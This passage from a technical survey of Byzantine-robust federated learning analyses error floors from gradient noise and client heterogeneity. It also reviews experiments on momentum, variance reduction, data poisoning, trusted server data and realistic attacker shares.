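The floor is of order $\delta\zeta^2$ for a good rule and does not grow as participation falls. The noise term disappears with training, so DeMoA closes the gap that FedRo leaves when clients compute one gradient per round. Lower participation does require more rounds, because the leading terms of the bound contain $T$ only in the product $pT$, the average number of times each client takes part. If a tenth of the clients report per round, the guarantee requires about ten times as many rounds, and so about as many messages in total as with full participation. The theorem also assumes that every client takes part in the first round.

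Participation at random creates noise of its own. Even if client $i$'s gradient is constant and exact, its momentum receives either $\alpha g_i$ or nothing, and the variance from this settles at about $\tfrac12\alpha(1-p)\|g_i\|^2$. Because this grows with the gradient, it acts like an addition to the growth coefficient $B^2$ and limits the share of malicious clients:

$$\delta<\frac{1}{60c\,(B^2+\alpha(1-p))},$$

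where $c$ is a constant of the aggregation rule. Otsuka and colleagues work this out for $c=10$, $\alpha=1$ and $B^2=0$ and call the result mild. At 10% participation it allows fewer than one malicious client in 540, which is not mild. Long runs use a smaller $\alpha$, though, and at $\alpha=0.01$ the limit rises to 18.5%.

In short runs, their experiments tested conditions the theorem does not cover. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, and 10% participation, DeMoA produced a more accurate image classifier than the alternatives in most settings when the server used centered clipping. It did poorly with some other aggregation rules, which they attribute to the share of malicious clients exceeding what those rules can withstand. They did not test attacks designed against stored momenta.

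DeMoA suits a consortium of hospitals better than a phone network. A server that stores a million parameters for each of a million clients needs about four terabytes, and most phones would report too rarely for their stored momentum to be useful. The proof covers only one gradient per client per round, so it does not apply to federated averaging with several local steps.

### Correcting drift under attack

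Without attackers, a standard remedy for drift is a control variate, a correction that each client adds to its local gradients. In SCAFFOLD, the best-known such method, client $i$ keeps an estimate $c_i$ of its own gradient and the server keeps an estimate $c$ of the average gradient. The client adds $c-c_i$ in every local step, so all clients move in nearly the same direction. Otsuka and colleagues consider SCAFFOLD unsuitable here because malicious clients could corrupt the shared correction.

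A robust rule for computing $c$ would limit the corruption but not remove it. Suppose clients A, B and C, with gradients $x-1$, $x-4$ and $x-7$, record their gradients at $x=0$ as estimates of −1, −4 and −7. A malicious client that copies A by reporting −1 moves the median from −4 to −2.5. Every honest client then has the corrected gradient $x-2.5$, so the honest updates agree, but they lead to $x=2.5$ instead of 4. The error is the same as when the server takes the median of uncorrected updates, because the correction moves the heterogeneity from the updates to the estimates used to compute $c$, where the attacker can still exploit it.

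Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, avoid this by turning each update towards a reference direction that the server computes from its own vetted dataset. Attackers cannot influence that dataset, but most of this theory assumes the server has no such trusted data.

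## Controlled experiments: separating noise from heterogeneity

According to the proofs, momentum and variance reduction can remove the part of the error floor that comes from gradient noise, but not the part that comes from heterogeneity. Checking this in training requires changing either the noise or the heterogeneity while holding the other fixed.

### Varying noise and heterogeneity separately

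Ruan and colleagues come closest to this design. In their main experiment, 17 clients train a small network with about 159,000 parameters on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They control the noise through the batch size, using either one image or 64 per gradient, and the heterogeneity through how they divide the data. For each digit, they use a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way to draw random shares) to decide how many of its images each client gets. With a parameter of 0.1, a few clients receive most of the images of a digit, and with a parameter of 10 all clients have a similar mix.

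The server uses the trimmed mean, one of the two medians, or Multi-Krum, which averages the several updates that Krum ranks highest. The baseline is plain averaging of the honest updates, with momentum. When all clients were honest, the results were:

| Data | Images per gradient | Robust rule without momentum | Robust rule with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven (0.1) | 64 | clearly below the baseline | no better |
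| Similar (10) | 1 | far below the baseline | about level with the baseline |
| Uneven (0.1) | 1 | below the baseline | better, but still below the baseline |

Momentum therefore closed the gap when noise caused it and had no effect when heterogeneity did. This is consistent with how much noise momentum and batching each remove. The momentum of 0.9 used here leaves about 5% of the noise variance, while a batch of 64 leaves 1.6% without any momentum, so the first row had hardly any noise left for momentum to remove.

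Robust rules make errors even when every client is honest, so runs without attackers can test the theory. A rule configured to withstand four malicious clients out of 17 has a coefficient of at least $4/13\approx0.31$ when all 17 are honest, compared with $4/9\approx0.44$ under attack.

The two settings are not completely independent, however. Giving each client only a few digits raises heterogeneity, but it also lowers noise because each client's images are more alike, as in the nine-point toy example. The amount of computation also differs, since each client computed 960,000 gradients over 15,000 rounds with batches of 64 and 30,000 over 30,000 rounds with single images. Comparisons with the baseline within each row are still fair because the baseline had the same data and batch size, but comparisons between rows are not. Ruan and colleagues also left out the fourth combination, similar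 data with large batches, which would have shown whether the gap closes when both sources are small.

They then made four of the 17 clients malicious, but only in the setting with uneven data across clients and gradients computed from single images. The attackers reversed the sign of their gradients, trained on wrong labels, or used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which shifts the honest average by a multiple of the honest standard deviation. Momentum improved training loss and accuracy in every case, but a gap to the baseline remained. These results agree with the theory but do not separate noise from heterogeneity, because no attacked run had similar data across clients or large batches. Some of the remaining gap may also come from noise that a momentum of 0.9 does not remove.

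The repeat on CIFAR-10 photographs has the same limitation. It used ResNet-20, a small image network, with batches of four and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Momentum again helped with and without attackers, but still did not reach the baseline. Ruan and colleagues reported the best result for each version, after trying five step sizes without momentum and up to 25 combinations of step size and momentum value with it. This difference in tuning probably exaggerates the advantage of momentum somewhat.

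A separate test checks the formula for the floor on a one-parameter problem. The problem has twenty honest clients, $\zeta^2=1$, and a growth coefficient $B^2$ that the experimenters can set freely.

The aggregation rule makes the largest error that $\kappa$ permits, always pushing the model away from the optimum. Training should stall at a squared gradient of $\kappa/(1-\kappa B^2)$, which for $\kappa=0.2$ rises from 0.2 at $B^2=0$ to 0.33 at $B^2=2$. The final error did rise with both $\kappa$ and $B^2$, with and without momentum. This confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show that any real rule performs this badly. With the settings that Ruan and colleagues list, $B^2$ must stay below 2.33, so $\kappa B^2$ never comes near 1, where the guarantee ends.

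### Variance reduction under attack

Wu and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests, with 50 honest and 20 malicious clients. They compared three kinds of update: gradients on one data point, gradients on batches of 50, and SAGA's corrected gradients. The server combined the clients' updates by taking their geometric median.

For logistic regression on IJCNN1, a dataset of about 50,000 points with 22 features, the variance of the honest updates was of order 0.1 for single points, 0.01 for batches and 0.001 for SAGA. The methods ranked the same way on final error under attack, with SAGA clearly the best. On COVTYPE, which has 581,012 points, batches and SAGA had variances of the same order and ended with similar errors, but SAGA reached its final error faster because it could take larger steps. On both datasets, lower variance among honest updates went with greater robustness, as the bound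 for a single round suggests.

A control experiment then removed heterogeneity by giving every honest client the whole IJCNN1 dataset. SAGA's error went to zero and the errors of the other two methods did not change, as the theorems predict for $\zeta^2=0$. But if the original division was random, there was little heterogeneity to remove, because each client already had about 1,000 points from the same source and the heterogeneity was only about a thousandth of the noise. Wu and colleagues therefore varied the noise widely but never tested highly uneven data. The control also used step sizes 50 times smaller, so the data was not the only difference between the two experiments.

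For a small neural network on MNIST, they report these accuracies with the geometric median:

| Attack | One image | Batches of 50 | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.5% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| Sign-flipping | 0.03% | 90.3% | 86.4% |
| Zero-gradient | 26.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |

In the sign-flipping attack, each malicious client sends −3 times the honest average. The plain average of all 70 updates is then $(50-60)/70$, or about −0.14, times the honest average, so the model moves in a direction that increases the loss. The same seems to have happened under the geometric median with single images, where accuracy was 0.03%, far below the 10% of random guessing.

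Noise can explain this failure. In a model with many parameters, the noise vectors of different clients are nearly perpendicular, while the 20 malicious vectors are identical, so their effects on the geometric median add up. A calculation shows that once the noise in an honest gradient is about ten times as long as the average gradient, the geometric median equals the malicious vector. Batches of 50 make the noise about seven times shorter, so the attack can succeed this way only if single-image noise is at least about 70 times as long as the average gradient.

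Batches of 50 beat SAGA in three of the table's four rows, by 1.6 to 3.9 points, so the table does not show that SAGA is better than large batches. SAGA won only under the zero-gradient attack, in which the malicious updates cancel the honest ones. With these numbers of clients, each malicious client sends −2.5 times the honest average, which is almost the same attack as sign-flipping. Yet accuracy under the zero-gradient attack was 9 points lower than under sign-flipping with batches, and 6 points higher with SAGA. The table has no error bars, and the batch method used a step size five times as large, so neither difference is good evidence about which method is more robust. The gap between both methods and single-image gradients does stand out. SAGA also needed far less computation than batches, because each client computed one new gradient per round instead of 50.

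### Momentum and rare digits

The researchers who proposed client momentum as a defence tested it in 2021 on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-20, 25 clients and batches of 32. Five clients were malicious in most runs, and 11 in the runs with inner-product manipulation. They varied the momentum for five aggregation rules. More momentum generally made training faster, more accurate and more stable, especially against inner-product manipulation and the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Both attacks hide small, coordinated shifts in the noise, so in theory momentum should help most against them.

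Centered clipping did best in almost every run and nearly matched training without attackers. It did so with malicious shares of 0.2 and 0.44, although its proof covers shares only up to 0.1. It was also much less sensitive to its clipping radius than the proof suggests. Radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 all gave good accuracy, even without momentum. These results may not hold on uneven data, where centered clipping did poorly in tests by Murata and colleagues.

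A second experiment from 2021 had no attackers. It used a version of MNIST thinned so that each digit was half as common as the one before, with the images shuffled and divided equally among 16 clients. Each client computed its gradient on a single image. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all stopped at about 75% accuracy, which is the share of the two most common digits. The trimmed mean and centered clipping did not have this problem.

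On average, 12 of the 16 clients draw one of the two common digits each round. A rule that takes the middle of the updates then reflects those 12 and excludes the rest. Because all the clients have the same mix of digits, this effect comes entirely from noise. Larger batches should reduce it, since each client's gradient would then include some of the rarer digits, but they would not help if each client held only one digit.

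### Double momentum with two in five clients malicious

Li and colleagues tested their double-momentum methods with 20 clients, eight of them malicious. They recorded the variance of honest updates under four attacks in logistic regression on the 32,561-point a9a dataset. Byz-VR-DM21, which uses recursive momentum, kept the variance low throughout, including after the model converged. Byz-DM21, which uses two ordinary momenta, had about the same variance as Byz-VR-MARINA, but the loss of Byz-VR-MARINA fluctuated much more under attack.

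Methods with similar variance among honest updates thus differed in robustness. One possible reason is that in Byz-VR-MARINA the attackers' errors add up in the server's estimate between full gradients. The methods also compressed their messages differently, which could have caused some of the fluctuation.

Li and colleagues then trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, once with evenly divided data and once with very uneven data. The server applied nearest-neighbor mixing before each aggregation rule. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy over four attacks, as an average of three runs:

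| Method | Geometric median, even | Geometric median, uneven | Trimmed mean, even | Trimmed mean, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients (BR-DIANA) | 51.6% | 48.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 42.9% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Single momentum (Byz-EF21-SGDM) | 64.1% | 20.2% | 64.1% | 20.5% |
| Double momentum (Byz-DM21) | 63.5% | 55.6% | 63.9% | 56.3% |
| Double momentum with variance reduction (Byz-VR-DM21) | 66.2% | 59.4% | 67.4% | 54.3% |

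The last two rows fit the theory fairly well. Both methods scored 7 to 13 points lower on uneven data, and reducing noise did not prevent this drop. Variance reduction added 2 to 4 points on even data, depending on the aggregation rule. On uneven data, it added 4 points with the geometric median, made almost no difference with the coordinate-wise median, and lowered the score by 2 points with the trimmed mean. Both methods have the same proven error floor, so an inconsistent difference between them is not surprising when heterogeneity makes up most of the error.

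The other rows are harder to explain. Byz-VR-MARINA has no noise term in its error floor, yet it did worse than plain gradients, even when the data was evenly split. Without attackers it reached only about 71%, while Byz-VR-DM21 reached more than 82%, so attacks explain only part of its poor performance. This supports the objection by Otsuka and colleagues that variance reduction based on occasional full gradients works poorly in deep learning. On a9a, however, with larger batches and no neural network, Byz-VR-MARINA was particularly effective against inner-product manipulation.

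The collapse of single momentum on uneven data is even stranger. It matched double momentum on even data but fell to 20% on uneven data, although the two methods have floors of the same order. Li and colleagues gave the newest gradient a weight of 0.1 in both methods. The second momentum halves the noise variance at that weight, so a single momentum with a weight of 0.05 would have been the fairer comparison. But extra noise alone probably does not explain the collapse, because single momentum did well on the even data, which were no less noisy. An interaction between compression and uneven data may be responsible, and a run without compression could test this.

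### Sorted data and faster methods

Shi and colleagues made the clients' data almost as heterogeneous as possible. They sorted MNIST by label, cut it into equal pieces and gave one piece to each honest client, so most had images of only one or two digits. They ran logistic regression with ten clients, two of them malicious, and a convolutional network (a standard type of image model) with 30 clients, five of them malicious. All the methods used batches of 32 and the same step size.

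With attackers present, logistic regression performed similarly with and without momentum. This matches the first row of Ruan and colleagues' results, which were obtained without attackers. Images of the same digit give similar gradients, and a batch of 32 averages out much of the remaining noise, so there is little left for momentum to remove.

Byrd-Nester, the accelerated method that Shi and colleagues proposed, converged faster than both other methods and reached higher accuracy with most aggregation rules. With the convolutional network, it was best in most cases, but momentum was competitive. The theory explains the faster convergence but does not guarantee a lower heterogeneity floor. All the runs lasted 45 passes over the data, so the slower methods may not have converged. Byrd-Nester can also take longer steps than ordinary momentum at the same step size, because it can give gradients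 more total weight. Longer runs, with the step size tuned for each method, would show whether the difference in accuracy lasts.

The paper proves nearly optimal query counts for two methods but does not test them, because they need complicated tuning. Its experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether optimal complexity matters in practice.

### Local steps and sample size

Of the experiments here, only the tests of FedRo vary the number of local steps, $K$. They used 150 clients, of which 15 were malicious on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and 30 on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten character images. $K$ ranged from 5 to 35, and each step was shortened in proportion, so the model could move about equally far in a round while each update averaged up to seven times as many gradients.

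Accuracy against the stronger attacks rose with the number of local steps $K$, as it should if the noise part of the floor is $\sigma^2/K$. However, clients with 35 local steps also did seven times as much computation as clients with five. To find out whether local steps have any benefit beyond averaging, one would have to compare them with a single step on a batch $K$ times as large. The tests also did not vary heterogeneity, so they do not show at what $K$ additional local steps stop helping.

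Another test varied how many clients the server sampled per round. Of the 150 clients, 30 were malicious, and training on FEMNIST ran for 500 rounds. FedRo failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients. The theorem guarantees an honest majority in every round, with 99% confidence, if the server samples at least 57. The matching negative result predicts failure only below about four. The experiment confirms that a threshold exists, but the two formulas only place it between about four and 57.

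### Fixed attacks, tuning and scale

Testing against a fixed list of attacks gives only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do. Shi and colleagues used nine attacks and scored each method by its worst result, which is better than averaging over attacks, but a tenth attack could still lower the score. The ranking of methods also changes with the attack. When Li and colleagues compared four variance-reduction methods on a9a, their own was best against sign-flipping and wrong labels, while Byz-VR-MARINA did especially well against inner-product manipulation and BR-LSVRG did especially well against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*.

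Even attacks that adapt to the aggregation rule may be far from the worst case. In the version of *A Little Is Enough* that Ruan and colleagues used, the attackers try six shifts in every round and choose the one that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest average. The shifts chosen in consecutive rounds may point in opposite directions, so that their errors partly cancel. An attacker who accepted a smaller error in each round but always pushed in the same direction could do more damage over the run.

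The lower bounds show that a problem exists on which every method has at least a certain error, but MNIST need not be that problem, so attacks on a given dataset may not reach the proven floor. The guarantees in the other direction are too weak to predict these results. With four malicious clients in 17, the known bound on the trimmed mean's coefficient is 3.85, which gives a guarantee only if $B^2$ is below 0.26. With eight in 20 and nearest-neighbor mixing, the bound on $\kappa$ is about 197, and an error bound of $197\,\zeta^2$ doesn't help explain why a classifier still reached 54% accuracy. The experiments therefore support the theory's account of which changes help, but they do not test its constants.

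A closer test would run all four combinations of high and low noise and heterogeneity under attack, measure $\sigma^2$ and $\zeta^2$ during training, and report the final squared gradient as well as the accuracy. None of these experiments does all of that. The choice of metric can also make a method look better than it is. Li and colleagues, for instance, report the highest test accuracy reached at any point in training, but a server under attack would have no way to identify that point and stop there.

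The models are also small. ResNet-20, the largest network named here, has about 270,000 parameters. No test had more than 150 clients, and none trained a language model, although phone keyboards are one of the main uses of federated learning. The experiment with rare digits gives some reason to expect trouble there, because a few common words make up a large share of ordinary text. A median-like rule applied to small batches might learn those words and neglect the rest, even without an attacker.

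## Poisoned data, trusted server data and evidence from deployed systems

Nearly all the proofs and experiments so far assume that a malicious client can send any update. In a real system, an attacker would have to break into the device and replace the training software to do that. Feeding bad data to an unmodified app is easier, and Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that attackers could poison the data on about ten times as many clients this way. If the error floors arose only from arbitrary updates, they would matter less in practice.

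### What an attacker can do with data alone

A client with poisoned data can send only updates that some dataset would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this limit with the function $\max(x,y)$, whose derivative with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no data can make it −100. The attacker usually also has to choose the data before training starts, so it cannot react to what other clients send.

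How much this restricts the attacker depends on the model. In the toy example the gradient is $x-a$, so an attacker who can choose the data point $a$ can produce any gradient. The mimic attack requires only a copy of client A's data.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, prove that this holds more generally. If attackers can choose their clients' data freely, no method can remove the floor of order $\delta\zeta^2/\mu$ in the loss. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, momentum with the trimmed mean reaches that order even against arbitrary updates, so a defence designed only for poisoned data cannot achieve a better one. The bounds on training time also match, apart from constants and a factor of $L/\mu$. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that defending against arbitrary updates is not excessive.

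They also consider honest clients with some bad data. Suppose a share $q$ of every honest client's points may be corrupt. The unavoidable excess loss is then of order

$$\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2+q\,\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance among a client's clean points. Variance reduction cannot remove this noise term, because even a full gradient includes the corrupt points. A client with nine points at 0 and one at 10, who knows that one point in ten may be corrupt, cannot tell whether the true average is 0 or 1. To reach the floor, each client has to apply a robust rule to the gradients of its own data points before it reports.

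Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that a few fully poisoned clients do more harm than the same amount of bad data spread over all clients, because heterogeneity is often large in practice. By their formula, this is true only if $\zeta^2$ is larger than $\sigma^2$, and in the toy example the two are equal.

### When the plain average is more accurate

Peng and colleagues restrict the attacker further, allowing it only to change labels. In softmax regression, a simple classifier, the gradient for an image is the image multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Each entry of that difference lies between −1 and 1, so a wrong label cannot make the gradient arbitrarily large. Peng and colleagues therefore assume that every poisoned client's full gradient lies within a distance $A$ of the honest average. They prove that this assumption holds for softmax regression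 with non-negative inputs, such as pixel values.

Under this assumption, the plain average has a simple error bound. It equals $1-\delta$ times the honest average plus $\delta$ times the poisoned average, so it is off by at most $\delta A$. With momentum, the floors are of order

$$\delta^2A^2\ \text{ for the plain average},\qquad \rho^2\,\zeta_{\max}^2\ \text{ for a robust rule},$$

with the same hidden constants. Here $\zeta_{\max}$ is again the largest honest distance from the average, and $\rho$ is a relative of $\sqrt\kappa$ that is at least $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ for $\delta$ up to one third. If $A=\zeta_{\max}$ and $\delta=0.1$, the plain average has a factor of 0.01 and the best conceivable robust rule 0.016. Peng and colleagues also prove that no method that treats all clients alike can beat the order $\delta^2\min(A,\zeta_{\max})^2$.

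The bound for a robust rule depends on how much honest clients differ, while the bound for the plain average depends on how extreme the poisoned data are. Suppose the fourth client in the toy example holds data with average $c$. Under the plain average, the model settles $|c-4|/4$ away from the target. Under the median, it settles $|c-4|/2$ away, but never more than 1.5. The plain average is more accurate when $c$ is between −2 and 10, limits that are twice as far from the target as the farthest honest client's average.

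Very uneven data make this condition easier to meet. If each honest client has images of only one class, its gradient is about as unusual as one computed from wrong labels. Peng and colleagues measured $A$ and $\zeta_{\max}$ during training and found them close in this case.

They then trained a small network on MNIST with ten clients, one of which changed some or all of its labels from $d$ to $9-d$. LFighter, in the last column, is a defence designed for flipped labels. It groups similar updates and discards the smaller, denser group.

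| Data (Dirichlet parameter) | Labels flipped | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Centered clipping | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar (5) | all | 94.2% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Uneven (0.1) | 60% | 93.7% | 88.9% | 92.3% | 93.8% |
| Uneven (0.1) | all | 83.3% | 80.5% | 83.1% | 94.5% |
| Very uneven (0.01) | none | 94.6% | 80.1% | 91.6% | 86.8% |
| Very uneven (0.01) | 60% | 93.6% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
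| Very uneven (0.01) | all | 85.1% | 72.6% | 82.8% | 81.6% |

On the most uneven data, the plain average performed best throughout, but it did not resist the attack better. It lost 9.5 points when all the labels were flipped, compared with 7.5 for the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean was already 14.5 points behind with no labels flipped, because robust rules make errors on honest data too.

The result did not hold on moderately uneven data when the attacker flipped every label; LFighter beat the plain average by 11 points there. It also did not hold for softmax regression on evenly divided data, where the plain average was clearly the least accurate. Peng and colleagues recommend the plain average when the data are heterogeneous enough, or when poisoned gradients are about as far from the average as honest ones. A server can hardly check the second condition without knowing which clients are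 poisoned.

Under federated averaging, an attacker may also gain influence by adding data. This analysis assumes that all clients hold the same number of data points and report after every gradient, but in practice a client with more data may take more local steps. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that adding flipped data makes an update longer and more harmful, which in effect raises $A$. They propose limiting how much data each client may use.

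### Performance on new data

The floors so far concern the loss on the honest clients' data or data distributions. A model usually does worse on new data than on its training data, and Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that arbitrary updates can widen this gap more than poisoned data can. Their proof uses uniform stability, which is the most that replacing one honest training example can change the loss on any example. It is also an upper bound on the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data.

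Their main results are for SMEA, a rule that averages the $n-b$ updates whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. Suppose the loss is convex, its gradients have length at most $C$, and each client holds $m$ points. After $T$ rounds with step size $\eta$, the stability bounds are

$$2\eta C^2T\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}+\frac{1}{(n-b)m}\right)\ \text{ for poisoned data},\qquad 2\eta C^2T\left(\sqrt\kappa+\frac{1}{(n-b)m}\right)\ \text{ for arbitrary updates.}$$

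In the second bound, $\kappa$ is relative to the largest variance in any single direction. For SMEA, $\sqrt\kappa$ is of order $\sqrt{\delta/(1-\delta)}$ unless $\delta$ is close to one half. If a tenth of the clients are malicious, the two rates are 0.11 and 0.33, ignoring constants.

An example with 15 clients, five of them malicious, shows where the gap comes from. Five honest clients send $C$ and five send $-C$, so the honest average is 0. The malicious clients send $2C$. The ten updates with the smallest variance are now those at $C$ and $2C$, and SMEA returns their average, $1.5C$. The malicious clients also watch what the honest ones send. If one honest training example changes, they switch to an enormous value, which SMEA discards, and the result drops to about 0. Changing a single example can therefore turn a large model update into almost none. An attacker who can only poison data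 cannot send $2C$, because its gradients cannot be longer than $C$, and cannot react to the honest clients, because its data are fixed in advance.

Boudou and colleagues explain why there is no such gap in the training loss. Proofs about training loss use only the smoothness of the honest clients' objective, and in the worst case both kinds of attacker distort the direction of a step equally.

The lower bound for arbitrary updates covers only SMEA with at least a third of the clients malicious. In simulations with 15 clients, arbitrary updates also did more harm than poisoned data when the malicious share was smaller, but whether the difference in that case is more than a constant factor is an open question. The $\sqrt\kappa$ term comes from assuming that honest gradients are as spread out as their maximum length allows. If they agree more closely, the same proof gives a smaller term, so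 variance reduction might help here too. Boudou and colleagues leave momentum to future work.

They suggest combining robust rules with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove that its update comes from a dataset it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. An attacker could still poison the dataset, but could no longer send arbitrary updates.

### A small trusted dataset at the server

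The lower bounds for heterogeneity rely on two situations in which the server receives identical messages. A server with clean data of its own has further evidence and may be able to tell the two apart. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use such data as follows:

1. The server collects a small clean dataset, typically 100 examples, and in each round computes its own update $g_0$ from it.
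2. It gives each client's update $g_i$ a trust score, the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative.
3. It rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, weighted by their trust scores.

The server's choice of data determines where the model settles. In the earlier example, nine clients have gradient $x$ and a tenth has gradient $x-10$. If 10% of the server's data resemble the tenth client's, the reference gradient is about $x-1$ and the model settles near 1. If all the server's data resemble the other nine clients', the model settles at 0.

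If the server's dataset is representative of the honest clients, heterogeneity adds only sampling noise. For clients A, B and C, the gradient at a random point from a random honest client has variance 12, half of it from heterogeneity. The average over $N$ such points has a squared error of $12/N$, or 0.12 for 100 points, while the mimic attack causes a squared error of 0.56 under plain averaging. But if all the points come from client A, the average is off by 3, and more data from A would not reduce the resulting squared error of 9.

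The theorem for FLTrust assumes the first case, with the server and all the clients drawing on the same distribution. It holds for any number of malicious clients. Its bound on the remaining distance from the best model shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ but grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is of little use for a neural network trained with 100 server examples. The experiments are more encouraging. On an unevenly divided version of MNIST, training on the server's 100 examples alone gave an error rate of 21%. Using the clients' updates reduced it to 5%, or to 6% when a fifth of the clients used an attack designed against FLTrust.

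Cao and colleagues also made the server's dataset less representative by taking more of it from a single class:

| Share from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (representative) | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The entries are error rates, and random guessing gives 90%. A moderate bias did little harm without an attack but left CIFAR-10 training vulnerable to one. Such bias is easy to introduce by accident. Cao and colleagues cite Google asking its employees to type on Gboard to create a clean dataset, but employees may not write like the app's other users.

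In *Bant*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues consider it unrealistic to require server data that represent every client. They score each client by how much its gradient lowers the loss on the server's data, which may come from a single honest source. The method then needs only one honest client per round. For convex losses, the proven floor is $3\zeta_{\max}^2$, which stays the same however rare attackers are, plus a term that shrinks roughly as $1/N$. When heterogeneity is evenly spread and a tenth of the clients are malicious, the trimmed mean's bound is smaller, at $0.84\,\zeta^2$, and the trimmed mean needs no server data. *Bant*'s method is therefore most useful when malicious clients may be in the majority.

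### How many clients attackers control in practice

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated in 2021 that attackers could poison the data of at most 0.1% of clients in a large phone network and fully control at most 0.01%. They based these figures on surveys and discussions with experts, not on observed attacks. For an app with a billion installations, 0.01% is 100,000 phones. They priced each phone at about $25, so the phones would cost about $2.5 million, and the attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious software up to date.

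At these shares, existing attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point when the server used the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum or norm bounding, which shortens long updates. The paper also calls plain averaging highly robust, but on weaker evidence. It scores each run by its highest accuracy in any round, yet notes that a single malicious client, once selected, can stop further learning under plain averaging. If the server samples 50 clients per round and 0.01% are malicious, it picks a malicious client about every 200 rounds. The model may reach a good accuracy before that and lose it afterwards.

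Under this estimate, with 0.1% of clients malicious and full participation, the lower bound on the floor for every method is only $0.00025\,\zeta^2$. Sampling raises the share of malicious clients that a rule has to tolerate, since one among 50 is 2%, but even then $\kappa$ can be as low as about 0.02. The median's worst-case floor, however, stays near $\zeta^2$ even with a single attacker. The objection that the theory assumes too strong an attacker is therefore reasonable for phone networks, where a poorly chosen rule may do more harm than the attackers.

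These tests were simulations on three public datasets, and Shejwalkar and colleagues do not report measurements of the error floor, gradient noise or heterogeneity in a live system.

The estimate does not apply to a group of banks or hospitals with at most 100 members, where a single malicious member is at least 1% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a takeover unlikely in such a group, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They also found that poisoned data had no effect in this setting, even under plain averaging.
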